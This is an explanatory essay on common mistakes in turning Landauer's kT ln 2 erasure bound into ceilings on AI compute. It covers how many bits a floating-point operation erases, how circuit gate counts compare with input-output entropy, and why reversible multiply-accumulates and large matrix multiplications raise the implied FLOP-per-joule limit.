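# Common errors in deriving AI compute ceilings from Landauer's bound

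## What Landauer's bound says and how people turn it into a ceiling

Landauer's bound is the least heat a computer can release when it erases one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the bound is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published it in 1961 in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, a paper about the ultimate physical limits on making computing circuits faster and more compact.

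Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy of kT ln 2 for erasing one bit, so dividing an energy supply by kT ln 2 gives the maximum number of erasures. A further division gives a maximum number of arithmetic operations, and some writers go on to derive a maximum amount of thinking. A claimed maximum of this sort is a compute ceiling. The underlying physics is sound, and experiments support it. The errors come in the later steps, mostly when people treat the bound as the minimum energy for something other than erasure.

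The mistake is older than the bound. In *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) recalled that in the 1950s people associated each binary element in a computer with an energy of about kT, enough for a signal to stand out above thermal noise, and then came to assume that every logic step had to dissipate that much. The signal does need that energy, but the argument doesn't show that the energy has to be lost. Landauer wrote of quick estimates in this field that "all of the first answers have been misleading."

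### What it means to lose a bit

A computer has to store each bit, a 0 or a 1, in a physical object with two stable states. Landauer modeled this object as a particle in a trough with two hollows separated by a hump. The particle represents 0 in the left hollow and 1 in the right, and the hump is high enough that thermal motion rarely knocks the particle across.

Landauer called a device logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely determine its inputs. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is reversible because its output determines its input. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, is irreversible because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. The simplest irreversible operation is erasure, which Landauer called RESTORE TO ONE. In his model, a bit is a particle in one of two hollows, and erasure must leave it in the right-hand hollow wherever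 it started.

Someone who knows where the particle is can move it to the right without losing any energy. If it is already there, they leave it alone. If it is on the left, they push it over the hump and recover the energy by braking it on the way down. But those are two different procedures, and a computer's circuits apply the same push whatever the data. Landauer showed that no single push can work from both starting positions without friction. Frictionless motion is reversible, so running such a push backwards would take a particle from rest in one place, under one force, to two different places, which mechanics forbids. Friction makes a single push possible by dissipating the difference between the two histories as heat.

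### Where kT ln 2 comes from

To find out how much heat, one needs entropy. Measured in bits, entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a state, given the probabilities of the possible states. Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, describes it as expected surprise: an outcome of probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p, and entropy is the average,

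H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has none, and a coin that lands heads one time in three has 0.92 bits. Thermodynamic entropy is the same quantity in different units, with one bit equal to k ln 2 joules per kelvin.

Now erase a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Beforehand the particle could be in either hollow, so the entropy is 1 bit. Afterwards it is certainly on the right, and the entropy is zero. Two equally likely states have merged into one, and the memory's entropy has dropped by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Hence Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

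Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, one joule allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, and most compute ceilings start from this number. Cooling the computer below the temperature of its surroundings does not lower the minimum total energy per bit. *Slysh haloes* (2026) notes that pumping heat Q from a machine at temperature T into warmer surroundings at T_amb takes work of at least Q(T_amb − T)/T. Adding that work to Q brings the minimum total per bit back to kT_amb ln 2.

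### The charge falls on lost information

A whole bit lost from a perfectly random memory is a special case. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, give the general form, which they call the Landauer cost:

heat ≥ kT ln 2 × (entropy of the inputs − entropy of what the machine keeps).

For example, the inputs to an AND gate with two random input bits have 2 bits of entropy. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so it has only 0.81 bits. A machine that keeps only the output has lost 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues analyze the same gate in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* and get 0.824 kT, which is the same amount of energy. Landauer's own paper gave 1.18 kT. That number is close to the loss in bits, so the error was probably one of units.

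The minimum heat depends on how likely each input is. DeBenedictis and colleagues also analyse an artificial synapse, a magnetic element that stores +1 or −1. In their example, a learning signal arrives in only one step out of a hundred, and it nearly always matches the value already stored. The stored value is therefore almost never overwritten, and the minimum heat is 0.0006 kT per step, less than a thousandth of kT ln 2. They point out that "kT ln 2 per operation" is a useful shorthand only under certain assumptions, chiefly that all inputs are equally likely.

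D'Ambrosia and colleagues list the other conditions. The machine begins and ends with the same average energy, it stays in thermal equilibrium with surroundings at temperature T, and a stored 0 has as many possible microscopic arrangements as a stored 1. It also discards its inputs once it has the output. This last condition matters a great deal for compute ceilings, because a machine that keeps its inputs beside the output loses no information, so the entropy difference and the minimum energy dissipated are both zero. Reversible computing exploits this. Some operations lose no information even without the extra copy. Ray and Crutchfield (2022), in *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing*, designed a superconducting circuit for one of them, which swaps 0 and 1. Landauer's *Information is Physical* makes the general point that a computer has no unavoidable energy consumption per step.

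### Experimental tests

Landauer's bound rested on thought experiments for half a century, until a group in Lyon ran the first direct test in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the experiment. The memory was a single microscopic bead in a trap with two wells, and the average heat released settled at kT ln 2 as the erasure cycles got longer.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, made the measurement more precise and added a control. They tracked a 200-nanometre fluorescent bead in water with a camera and, every 10 milliseconds, used electrodes to push it as though it sat in a trough with two hollows and a hump between them. To erase, they lowered the hump, tilted the trough to the right, raised the hump again and levelled the trough. In the control they did the same without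 the tilt, so the bead ended up in either hollow at random. Extrapolated to very slow cycles, erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work, close to the predicted 0.69 kT, and the control took 0.05 kT, where theory predicts zero.

The control experiment shows why a ceiling should not assign a minimum energy of kT ln 2 to every operation. The experimenters moved the bead in almost the same way but did almost no work on it, because there were two possible states before and two after. The work also varied between runs and was below kT ln 2 in some erasure runs, so the bound limits the average rather than each single event. These figures cover only the work done on the bead, and the camera, lamp and computer used far more energy.

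The same laboratory then tested the general form. Gavrilov, Chétrite and Bechhoefer (2017), in *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form*, erased a bit that was partly predictable, with the bead in the left hollow one time in three. The entropy formula gives 0.64 kT, and they measured 0.58 ± 0.07 kT. That result alone is too close to kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT, to settle much, but with a different procedure they traced the entropy curve over its whole range, and the data followed it without any fitting. To get the lower work, they had to stretch the trough first, in a way that suited the bead's odds. When they only lowered the hump, the work approached the full kT ln 2 whatever the odds were.

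Erasing a known bit takes little energy only if the machine was designed to use that knowledge. The program and its input determine every bit inside a working computer, which might suggest that the bits have zero entropy and take no energy to erase. Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* explains why this saving isn't automatic. A mechanism built to merge two states lets the particle expand into new space without extracting any work, then uses work to compress it again, even when only one of the two states could have occurred.

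Faster erasure also takes more energy. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, made a one-bit memory from a micromechanical cantilever, a tiny springboard that swings about 1,090 times a second. Erasures lasting around a hundred times the cantilever's settling time come within 1% of the bound. In faster erasures, the excess over the bound grows in inverse proportion to the duration; the fit for their simplest procedure implies about 1.1 kT for an erasure that takes ten swings. When an erasure ends before the cantilever can shed its heat, even an idealised procedure needs kT instead of kT ln 2. A ceiling that uses kT ln 2 therefore describes a machine that erases bits very slowly.

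### From joules to thoughts

Compute ceilings are usually stated in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form of scientific notation. The standard 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed, and FLOP/J, which is FLOP/s divided by watts, measures its energy efficiency. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, takes 10¹² FLOP/J as a fair figure for AI hardware in 2026.

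Erasures per joule are a different unit. Sharma lists 3.48 × 10²⁰ bit operations per joule in the same column as the FLOP/J of real chips, though he warns that the rows are not strictly comparable and rests none of his results on the Landauer figure. To get from one unit to the other, and then on to intelligence, takes a chain of divisions:

thought ≤ energy available ÷ kT ln 2 ÷ bits erased per FLOP ÷ FLOP per unit of thought

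Writers rarely set out the whole argument from Landauer's bound to an AI compute ceiling. Epoch AI's *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, a study of the transistor technology in nearly all present chips, goes as far as multiplying FLOP/J by joules per year to get FLOP per year. Sharma goes on to express compute in human-brain equivalents, multiplying power by FLOP/J and dividing by the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s he assigns to a brain. The full argument uses a FLOP/J figure derived from Landauer's bound in these calculations.

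Under the same physics, the compute ceiling depends on how many bits each FLOP is assumed to erase. At 300 kelvin, a kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) is enough to erase at most 1.25 × 10²⁷ bits. That could run a brain at Sharma's rate for about 4,000 years if each FLOP erases one bit, but only four years if each FLOP erases a thousand.

Each step in the derivation makes an assumption. Starting from the available energy assumes that energy runs out before chips, money or time. It also assumes that all the energy goes to erasing bits and none to moving data or converting power, but this can only raise the estimate, so it doesn't invalidate the upper limit.

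People who divide an energy budget by kT ln 2 to get a ceiling assume that computing has to erase bits. If a machine can do the same work while erasing fewer bits, the same energy allows more computation, and the bound alone sets no ceiling. They also make a milder assumption, that hardware could reach the bound, though present chips are a long way above it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* states this second assumption explicitly, estimating about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of progress in chip technology if it approaches Landauer's limit.

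The next step is to estimate the number of bits erased per FLOP. Using a single figure assumes that it holds for every circuit, number format and set of data, and that the minimum energies for separate operations add up to the minimum for the whole computation. The essay *AI timelines on the precipice* divides Landauer-based estimates of 2 × 10²² and 10²³ logical operations per second in the brain by 409 to get roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, skip this conversion. They count 12 bits, or 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, for each token (the word fragment that a language model reads or writes) and conclude that the US electricity grid could in principle power about 10³⁸ tokens a year. By their own account, a token takes about 10¹² FLOP. Counting 12 bits per token makes sense if the machine erases nothing while computing its output, but if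 each FLOP erased just one bit, the minimum energy would be about eighty billion times higher.

The last division assumes that a given amount of thought takes a fixed number of FLOP, whatever the algorithm. Even for the human brain, the usual reference point, Sharma reports estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, depending on which events in the brain count as operations. Some writers don't use FLOP at all. *Bits per joule* uses 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule as a benchmark in a framework for intelligence. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) caps the growth of an AI system's capability by multiplying the maximum erasure rate, which comes from Landauer's bound, by an assumed gain in capability per bit, which the bound doesn't constrain.

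## How many bits one floating-point operation erases

The most common mistake in deriving a compute ceiling is to divide one joule by kT ln 2 and treat the result, 3.5 × 10²⁰, as FLOP/J. That is right only if each FLOP erases exactly one bit, and ordinary arithmetic erases far more. Adding two random 32-bit integers takes in 64 bits, so a machine that keeps only a 32-bit sum loses 32 bits, even if the intermediate steps erase nothing. Epoch AI notes that Landauer's bound yields a limit in FLOP/J only when combined with data on bit erasures per FLOP.

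Published estimates range from 1 to about 1,000 bits per operation, and the compute ceiling varies by the same factor. Most of the spread comes from the method used. Some writers compare the number of bits that enter an operation with the number that leave it. Others count the logic gates in a circuit that performs the operation and assume each gate erases one bit.

### Published counts

In a research note, Forethought estimates how many bits a FLOP erases by comparing its inputs with its outputs. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate results and rounds the total to 10. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, that allows 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude above Forethought's figure of about 10¹³ FLOP/J for today's chips. Forethought describes the result as a ballpark for non-reversible computing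 and adds that reversible computing could go further.

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, says that at a precision of N bits, an ideal design with reversible gates loses about N bits per FLOP, and a more realistic one loses N log N. For N = 10, Takahashi puts the loss at roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The formula gives 10 to 33 bits, which is at most 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the printed figure is at least ten times too high. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument that physics allows a device to match the brain's 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts, because that budget allows 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation, far more than either figure.

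Tkachenko (2025), *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, also gives a figure of about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, but for a 32-bit FLOP. This is equivalent to erasing 35 bits, or roughly one for each bit of the number format. Tkachenko calls it a "naive application" of the bound to digital hardware.

Gate counts come out much higher. One essayist estimated the human brain's FLOP/s using a divisor of 409, the number of gates in a 32-bit adder. Such an adder consists of one half adder, which adds two bits, and 31 full adders, which also add a carry from the column before. The essayist counts an XOR gate (output 1 when its two inputs differ) as five AND gates, so a half adder has 6 gates and a full adder has 13, and 6 + 31 × 13 = 409. An earlier version of the estimate used 200,000, the ratio of logical operations to FLOP in a datacentre chip, so the new divisor alone raises the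 estimate almost 500-fold.

The count of 409 is too high for the XOR gates and leaves out part of floating-point addition. An XOR gate with random inputs turns 2 bits of entropy into 1, so it loses one bit, not five. The circuit also only adds integers, while a floating-point adder needs more gates to shift one number until the exponents match and to round the result.

Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication*, calculated an energy limit for digital chips to compare with their proposed optical hardware. They assumed that a 32-bit multiply-accumulate, which replaces c with c + ab, takes about 1,000 gates, and they counted kT ln 2 for each gate. This gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules (3 attojoules) per multiply-accumulate. A multiply-accumulate usually counts as two FLOP, so their figure amounts to about 500 bits erased per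 FLOP.

*Quantum dynamics for energetic advantage in a charge-based classical full-adder* (2022) also uses 1,000, as the maximum number of single-bit operations in one FLOP, and warns that the number depends heavily on the processor. It converts in the other direction, from a real machine's FLOP to bit operations. The supercomputer Frontier TDS performed 63 billion FLOP per joule, which becomes 6.3 × 10¹³ bit operations per joule. This falls short of Landauer's bound by a factor of 5.6 million, compared with 5.6 billion if each FLOP counted as one bit operation.

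| Count | Operation | Bits per FLOP | Implied ceiling at 300 K (FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain division by kT ln 2 | Any | 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Forethought | 8-bit FLOP | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Takahashi, N to N log N | 10-bit FLOP | 10 to 33 | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Takahashi, N to N log N | 32-bit FLOP | 32 to 160 | 2 × 10¹⁸ to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Tkachenko | 32-bit FLOP | 35 | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Essay on AI timelines | 32-bit addition | 409 | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ |
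| Hamerly and colleagues | 32-bit multiply-accumulate | 500 (1,000 per multiply-accumulate) | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Charge-based full-adder paper | FLOP, upper estimate | 1,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Counting transistors widens the range much further. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes a four-processor machine that performs 7.4 × 10¹⁵ computations per kilowatt-hour. If each computation discards one bit, the machine is eleven orders of magnitude above the bound. The paper also includes a pessimistic extreme for the same machine, in which every one of the 4.3 billion transistors discards a bit. It gives the remaining gap as three orders of magnitude, but its own numbers yield a factor of about 40.

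### Why gate counts grow with the square of the precision

Multiplication accounts for most of the gates in a multiply-accumulate. As in long multiplication on paper, a multiplier multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, then adds up the columns. In binary, an AND gate multiplies two digits, because the product of two bits is 1 only when both are 1. Multiplying two N-bit numbers therefore takes N² AND gates, plus roughly N² small adders to sum the one-bit products.

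A Braun multiplier for N-bit numbers is a grid of N² AND gates and N(N − 1) one-bit adders of five gates each, which matches the gate counts that Hamerly and colleagues list. Doubling the precision roughly quadruples the multiplier's gate count but only doubles that of an N-bit adder, which needs about N one-bit adders.

| Integer multiplier | 8-bit | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
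| Braun, gates | 344 | 1,456 | 5,984 | 24,256 |
| Braun, minimum heat at kT ln 2 per gate (attojoules) | 1.0 | 4.2 | 17 | 70 |
| Wallace and Booth, gates | 33 | 221 | 1,077 | 4,709 |

The bottom row is for a faster design that recodes one of the numbers to get fewer rows of products, then adds the rows in a tree. Hamerly and colleagues took their figure of 1,000 gates from about this level. The 8-bit entry in this row looks too low. They say that moving from 32 bits to 8 cuts the limit by a factor of 16, but in this row it falls by a factor of 33. They also give the 8-bit version 168 transistors, which is enough for six standard CMOS full adders, and an 8-bit multiplier needs several times that many. The 32-bit entry may be too low for the same reason. Replacing it with the Braun count raises the limit for a 32-bit multiplication from 3 attojoules to 17.

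All of these are integer multipliers, and a floating-point multiplier is smaller than its format suggests. A standard 32-bit number stores 23 binary digits and has an implicit leading 1, so the circuit multiplies 24-bit numbers and only adds the exponents. By the Braun formula, multiplying the digits takes 3,336 gates, compared with 5,984 for 32-bit integers. Specifying "a 16-bit FLOP" doesn't fix the gate count either, because the standard 16-bit format has 11 significant bits and needs 671 gates, while bfloat16, which is common in AI, has 8 and needs 344.

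The work grows with the square of the numbers' length because of long multiplication, and this isn't a law. For very long numbers, programmers use algorithms whose work grows more slowly, though these rarely save work on numbers of the length that neural networks use.

Comparing inputs with outputs gives a minimum loss that grows only in proportion to N. If two random N-bit numbers go in and one N-bit result is kept, the machine loses at least N bits. The Braun gate count is 43 times this minimum at 8 bits and 187 times at 32 bits.

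### A multiplication small enough to check by hand

Multiplying two 2-bit numbers, a and b, shows where the difference comes from. Each is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so together they carry 4 bits of entropy. In binary, a is a₁a₀ and b is b₁b₀. The circuit has two half adders and four AND gates, which compute a₀b₀, a₀b₁, a₁b₀ and a₁b₁. The product a₀b₀ is the ones digit of the answer. One half adder adds a₀b₁ and a₁b₀ to get the twos digit and a carry. The other adds that carry to a₁b₁ to get the fours and eights digits.

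Suppose that each gate discards its inputs once it has its output.

- **The AND gates.** Each has two random inputs and so loses the usual 1.19 bits. Four gates lose 4.75 bits.
- **The half adder for the twos digit.** A total of 0 or 2 reveals both inputs. A total of 1 doesn't reveal which input was the 1, and that costs one bit. It happens in 6 cases out of 16, so the average loss is 0.375 bits.
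- **The half adder for the fours digit.** This one loses nothing. The carry is 1 only when all four input digits are 1, and then a₁b₁ is 1 too. A total of 1 can therefore only mean that a₁b₁ was 1 and the carry was 0.

The whole circuit loses 5.1 bits, so it must release at least 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. *Minimally dissipative multi-bit logical operations* (Klinger and Rotskoff, 2025) shows that a single AND gate loses as many bits as a single NAND or OR gate.

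Now treat the multiplication as one step that turns a pair of numbers into a product. There are 16 equally likely pairs and only seven possible products:

| Product | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that give it | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The inputs have 4 bits of entropy and the product has 2.4, so the operation loses 1.6 bits and must release at least 4.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Three quarters of the loss comes from the zeros, because a product of 0 could have come from any of seven pairs. The rest comes from losing the order of the inputs, as when 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 both give 6.

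If the machine keeps a and b beside the product, it loses nothing, since there are 4 bits before and 4 bits after.

The result for the circuit also depends on what counts as a gate. A half adder usually consists of an XOR gate for the sum and an AND gate for the carry, each with its own copy of the inputs. If both gates discard their copies, the two half adders lose 2.9 bits instead of 0.375, and the eight gates together lose 7.7 bits, close to the 8 bits predicted by the rule of one bit per gate.

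| How the 2-bit multiplication is done | Bits lost |
|---|---|
| One bit charged for each of eight gates | 8 |
| Eight separate gates that discard their inputs | 7.7 |
| Four AND gates and two half adders that discard their inputs | 5.1 |
| One step that discards a and b | 1.6 |
| One step that keeps a and b | 0 |

### How a circuit can lose more bits than it receives

A circuit with 4 bits of input can lose 5.1 bits because each input digit goes to two AND gates. The four gates receive eight digits in total, and each gate discards its own copies separately.

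*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two people, Alice and Bob, who are far apart and hold copies of the same random bit. When Alice erases hers, no information is lost overall, because Bob still has the bit. But Alice can't use Bob's copy, so to her the bit is random, and she must release kT ln 2 of heat to erase it. A gate is in the same position whenever the information it discards survives elsewhere in the circuit.

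Wolpert and Kolchinsky (2018), in *Thermodynamics of computing with circuits*, turned this into a general formula. If a circuit runs its gates one at a time, and each gate resets its inputs afterwards, the minimum heat in units of kT ln 2 is

Σ over gates (entropy of the gate's inputs − entropy of its output).

They proved that this sum is never smaller than the entropy drop of the whole computation. In the 2-bit multiplication, the sum is 5.1 bits and the whole drop is 1.6, so dividing the work among gates that act separately adds 3.5 bits' worth of heat.

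Condon and colleagues point out that if a copy of a and b survives elsewhere, the entropy drop for the whole system is zero, but such a circuit's gates release the same heat as before. All of that heat is then avoidable. To eliminate it, the designer has to change the circuit as well as save the inputs.

Mass-produced gates raise the 2-bit multiplier's total from 5.1 to 5.3 units of heat. Condon and colleagues show that the ideal gate for a known set of probabilities releases log₂(q/p) units, where p is the probability of its input and q the probability of its output. A half adder designed for two random bits therefore releases one unit whenever its inputs differ. In the multiplier's fours column, the inputs differ in 3 cases out of 16, so a standard half adder there releases an average of 0.19 units, while a custom one would release none.

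Engineers knew long before these proofs that a circuit can erase more bits than its function requires. Gershenfeld (1996), in *Signal entropy and the thermodynamics of computation*, studied a circuit that sorts two bits, using an OR gate for the larger and an AND gate for the smaller. Sorting merges 01 with 10 and leaves 00 and 11 alone, so it loses half a bit. In CMOS, however, the inputs and outputs are stored as separate charges, and the circuit clears the inputs whatever the outputs are. That merges four states into one and loses 2 bits. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (2025) describes a more efficient superconducting OR-AND circuit that dissipates energy only when its inputs differ, with total dissipation just twice the Landauer limit.

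### Is one bit per gate a minimum?

The usual figure of one bit erased per gate is a convention. An AND gate that discards its inputs but keeps its output loses 1.19 bits, and one that clears its inputs without using the output, as in Gershenfeld's CMOS circuit, loses 2. *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing* (2019) analyses a gate that keeps its inputs and overwrites its previous output. That gate loses at most one bit, whatever two-input function it computes. If the old output came from unrelated random inputs, an AND gate of this kind loses 0.81 bits, the entropy of its output.

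Hamerly and colleagues treat one bit per gate as a minimum, writing that any digital computer with irreversible gates must use at least kT ln 2 times its gate count. The fours column of the 2-bit multiplier is a counterexample, because a half adder is irreversible in general but loses no information on the inputs it receives there.

Condon and colleagues found much larger exceptions. They studied a standard circuit for sorting n random bits, which has a number of gates proportional to n log² n, all irreversible. They proved that the circuit's minimum heat grows only in proportion to n. Most of its gates receive nearly predictable inputs, so they erase little information.

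The heat also depends on how the gates are arranged. A circuit can check whether n random bits are all 1 by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, or by running through the bits one after another. Both designs use the same number of AND gates. When each gate keeps its inputs and a later step erases the intermediate results, the pairwise design produces excess heat, beyond what the function itself requires, that grows with n. In the sequential design, the excess heat stays below a fixed amount however large n is, because the running result is almost certainly 0 after the first few bits, and erasing a nearly certain bit takes almost no energy.

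These results assume gates that are perfectly suited to their inputs and work extremely slowly. Condon and colleagues call this a "spherical cow" assumption, and nobody builds chips that way. The results still show that a gate count estimates the minimum heat of a conventional design, and isn't a physical limit that applies to each gate.

The method used above can't give an exact figure for a full-sized multiplier, because two 32-bit numbers form 2⁶⁴ pairs. Condon and colleagues proved that working out the ideal gates for an arbitrary circuit is PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. They also showed that a program can approximate the answer to any desired accuracy by feeding the circuit random inputs and recording what each gate receives. Nobody who quotes a gate count in a compute ceiling seems to have done this.

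### Which count answers which question

A gate count is suitable for estimating the least heat a chip could release if it kept today's logic design and its gates became as efficient as possible. The number of bits erased depends on the precision, the number format and the design of the multiplier, and is between 1,000 and 6,000 for a 32-bit multiplication.

Comparing the information in the inputs with the information in the output gives the minimum number of bits erased by any machine that discards its inputs, whether it uses gates, light or a single physical process that handles all the digits together. If an operation takes two random N-bit numbers and returns an N-bit result, this minimum is at least N bits. The minimum is lower if the inputs are partly predictable.

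Forethought's derivation presents 10 bits per FLOP as the limit of non-reversible computing, but conventional gates would lose far more than 2 bits on intermediate results. To erase only 10 bits, a machine would have to do nearly all of its internal work without erasing anything, or do the whole operation as one physical process. With the 344 gates of an 8-bit Braun multiplier, the ceiling is 10¹⁸ operations per joule, which is about 5 orders of magnitude above today's chips rather than 6.5. The 6.5 figure is reasonable for a machine that is largely reversible inside but still erases its inputs.

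Ten bits isn't a minimum for every machine either, because that figure assumes the machine erases both inputs after each FLOP. Hamerly and colleagues acknowledge that a multiply-accumulate that keeps a and b is technically reversible, so it doesn't have to erase any bits.

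## Charging for the whole computation instead of each operation

Multiplying the number of FLOP by a figure for bits erased per FLOP gives the right minimum energy only if the machine has to discard that many bits at every step. Landauer's bound applies to the information that the whole computation discards, which can be far less. Wolpert and Kolchinsky proved that the sum of the gates' separate minimums can exceed the minimum for the whole computation. In a neural network, where each number takes part in thousands of operations, the sum can be hundreds of times larger.

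*Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) models each step of a logical deduction as an irreversible operation that commits or erases at least one bit, then multiplies the number of steps by kT ln 2 to get a minimum energy. The result follows from that assumption, but deductive steps don't have to be irreversible. For example, someone who writes each new conclusion on a blank line below the premises can take a thousand steps without erasing anything.

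### Undoing a multiply-accumulate

The arithmetic of a neural network consists almost entirely of multiply-accumulates, in which c becomes c + ab. Suppose that a, b and c are whole numbers of w bits each, and that the machine drops any carry beyond the last bit, as ordinary processors do. The numbers then wrap around at 2^w like the hours on a clock, and the step is

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c + ab mod 2^w).

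The machine still has a and b, so it can compute ab again and subtract it:

(c + ab) − ab = c (mod 2^w).

Every final state therefore comes from exactly one starting state. The step loses no information, and Landauer's bound sets no minimum for its heat.

Dropping the carry doesn't lose information, because the carry can be worked out from the remaining numbers. With 8-bit numbers, take c = 200, a = 10 and b = 9. Then c + ab is 290, which wraps around to 34. Subtracting 90 from 34 gives −56, which wraps back to 200. A chip that stops at the largest number instead of wrapping around does lose information, because 200 + 90 and 210 + 90 both become 255.

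Liu and Zhao (2020), in *Differentiate Everything with a Reversible Embeded Domain-Specific Language*, give the general rule that adding any function of some stored numbers to a separate number is exactly reversible in integer or fixed-point arithmetic, even if the function itself can't be inverted. (Fixed-point numbers are whole numbers with an agreed scale, such as a count of thousandths.) A machine can therefore add thousands of products into one register and restore its original value by subtracting them. It can't undo a step that sets c to ab, because that step overwrites the old value of c.

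Floating-point arithmetic breaks the rule because it rounds. The bfloat16 format has 8 significant bits, so just above 256 it can represent only even numbers. If ab is 256, then c = 0 and c = 1 both give 256, and subtracting 256 then gives 0. Every c from −0.5 to 1 gives 256, and nearly half of the format's bit patterns fall in that range. Liu and Zhao ignore these rounding errors in their programming language for convenience, and list this among the features that would not work on reversible hardware.

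A machine can save the information that rounding discards. *Automatic Verification of Floating-Point Accumulation Networks* (2025) describes algorithms that return both a rounded sum and its exact rounding error, which is itself a floating-point number. In the bfloat16 example with c = 1, the sum is 256 and the error is 1, so 256 + 1 − 256 recovers c. Similar algorithms exist for multiplication and fused multiply-add. But each addition done this way leaves an extra number in memory, which the machine must eventually clear.

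Fixed-point sums avoid the problem. Physical simulations in floating point usually fail to return to their starting state when run forwards and then backwards. *An Exact Bitwise Reversible Integrator* (2022) computes forces in floating point but updates the motion in fixed point. Rounding the forces doesn't prevent reversal, because the same positions give the same rounded force on the way back. By the same reasoning, a multiply-accumulate can round ab and still be reversible if it adds the result to c exactly.

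Some steps in a neural network do have to lose information or store it elsewhere. *Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) considers a network that shrinks a stored fixed-point number by multiplying it by a fraction z. Halving 6 or 7 and rounding down gives 3, so the network can undo the step only if it keeps the remainder. The method saves these remainders in a buffer and packs part of them into the space the multiplication frees. The net storage is log₂(1/z) bits per step, which is one bit for halving a number and 0.15 bits for reducing it by a tenth.

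### Multiplying two large matrices

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³ (6.9 × 10¹⁰) multiply-accumulates, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The product has only 4,096² (1.7 × 10⁷) entries, so at 16 bits per entry it holds at most 2.7 × 10⁸ bits.

If each FLOP erased one bit, the multiplication would release at least 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules at 300 kelvin. If the machine instead keeps the two original matrices, loses no information during the calculation and eventually erases the product, the minimum falls by a factor of 512, to 7.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The ceiling rises by the same factor, from 3.5 × 10²⁰ to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP/J. That is 5,120 times the ceiling at Forethought's 10 bits per FLOP.

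The factor of 512 is specific to this size of matrix. Each entry of the product is a sum of k products, where k is the number of columns in the first matrix, so it takes 2k FLOP and holds N bits, which gives 2k/N FLOP per bit erased. Doubling k doubles the ceiling, so Landauer's bound doesn't give a single maximum FLOP/J for matrix multiplication, even at a fixed precision. Hamerly and colleagues use similar arithmetic in their optical design. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes mnk multiply-accumulates but only mk + nk + mn numbers go in or out, so a device that uses energy mainly for input and output becomes more efficient as the matrices grow.

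To reach the higher ceiling, the machine must clear all its workspace reversibly, for example by copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards. A sum of 4,096 products of 16-bit whole numbers can need 44 bits, so a machine that keeps the top 16 has 28 left over. If it erases them, the total erased rises to 44 bits per entry and the advantage over one bit per FLOP falls from a factor of 512 to 186. Saving a 16-bit rounding error for each multiply-accumulate would take 1.1 × 10¹² bits, or 4,096 times the size of the product. Erasing all of those could mean losing as many as 8 bits per FLOP, close to the 10 that Forethought assumed.

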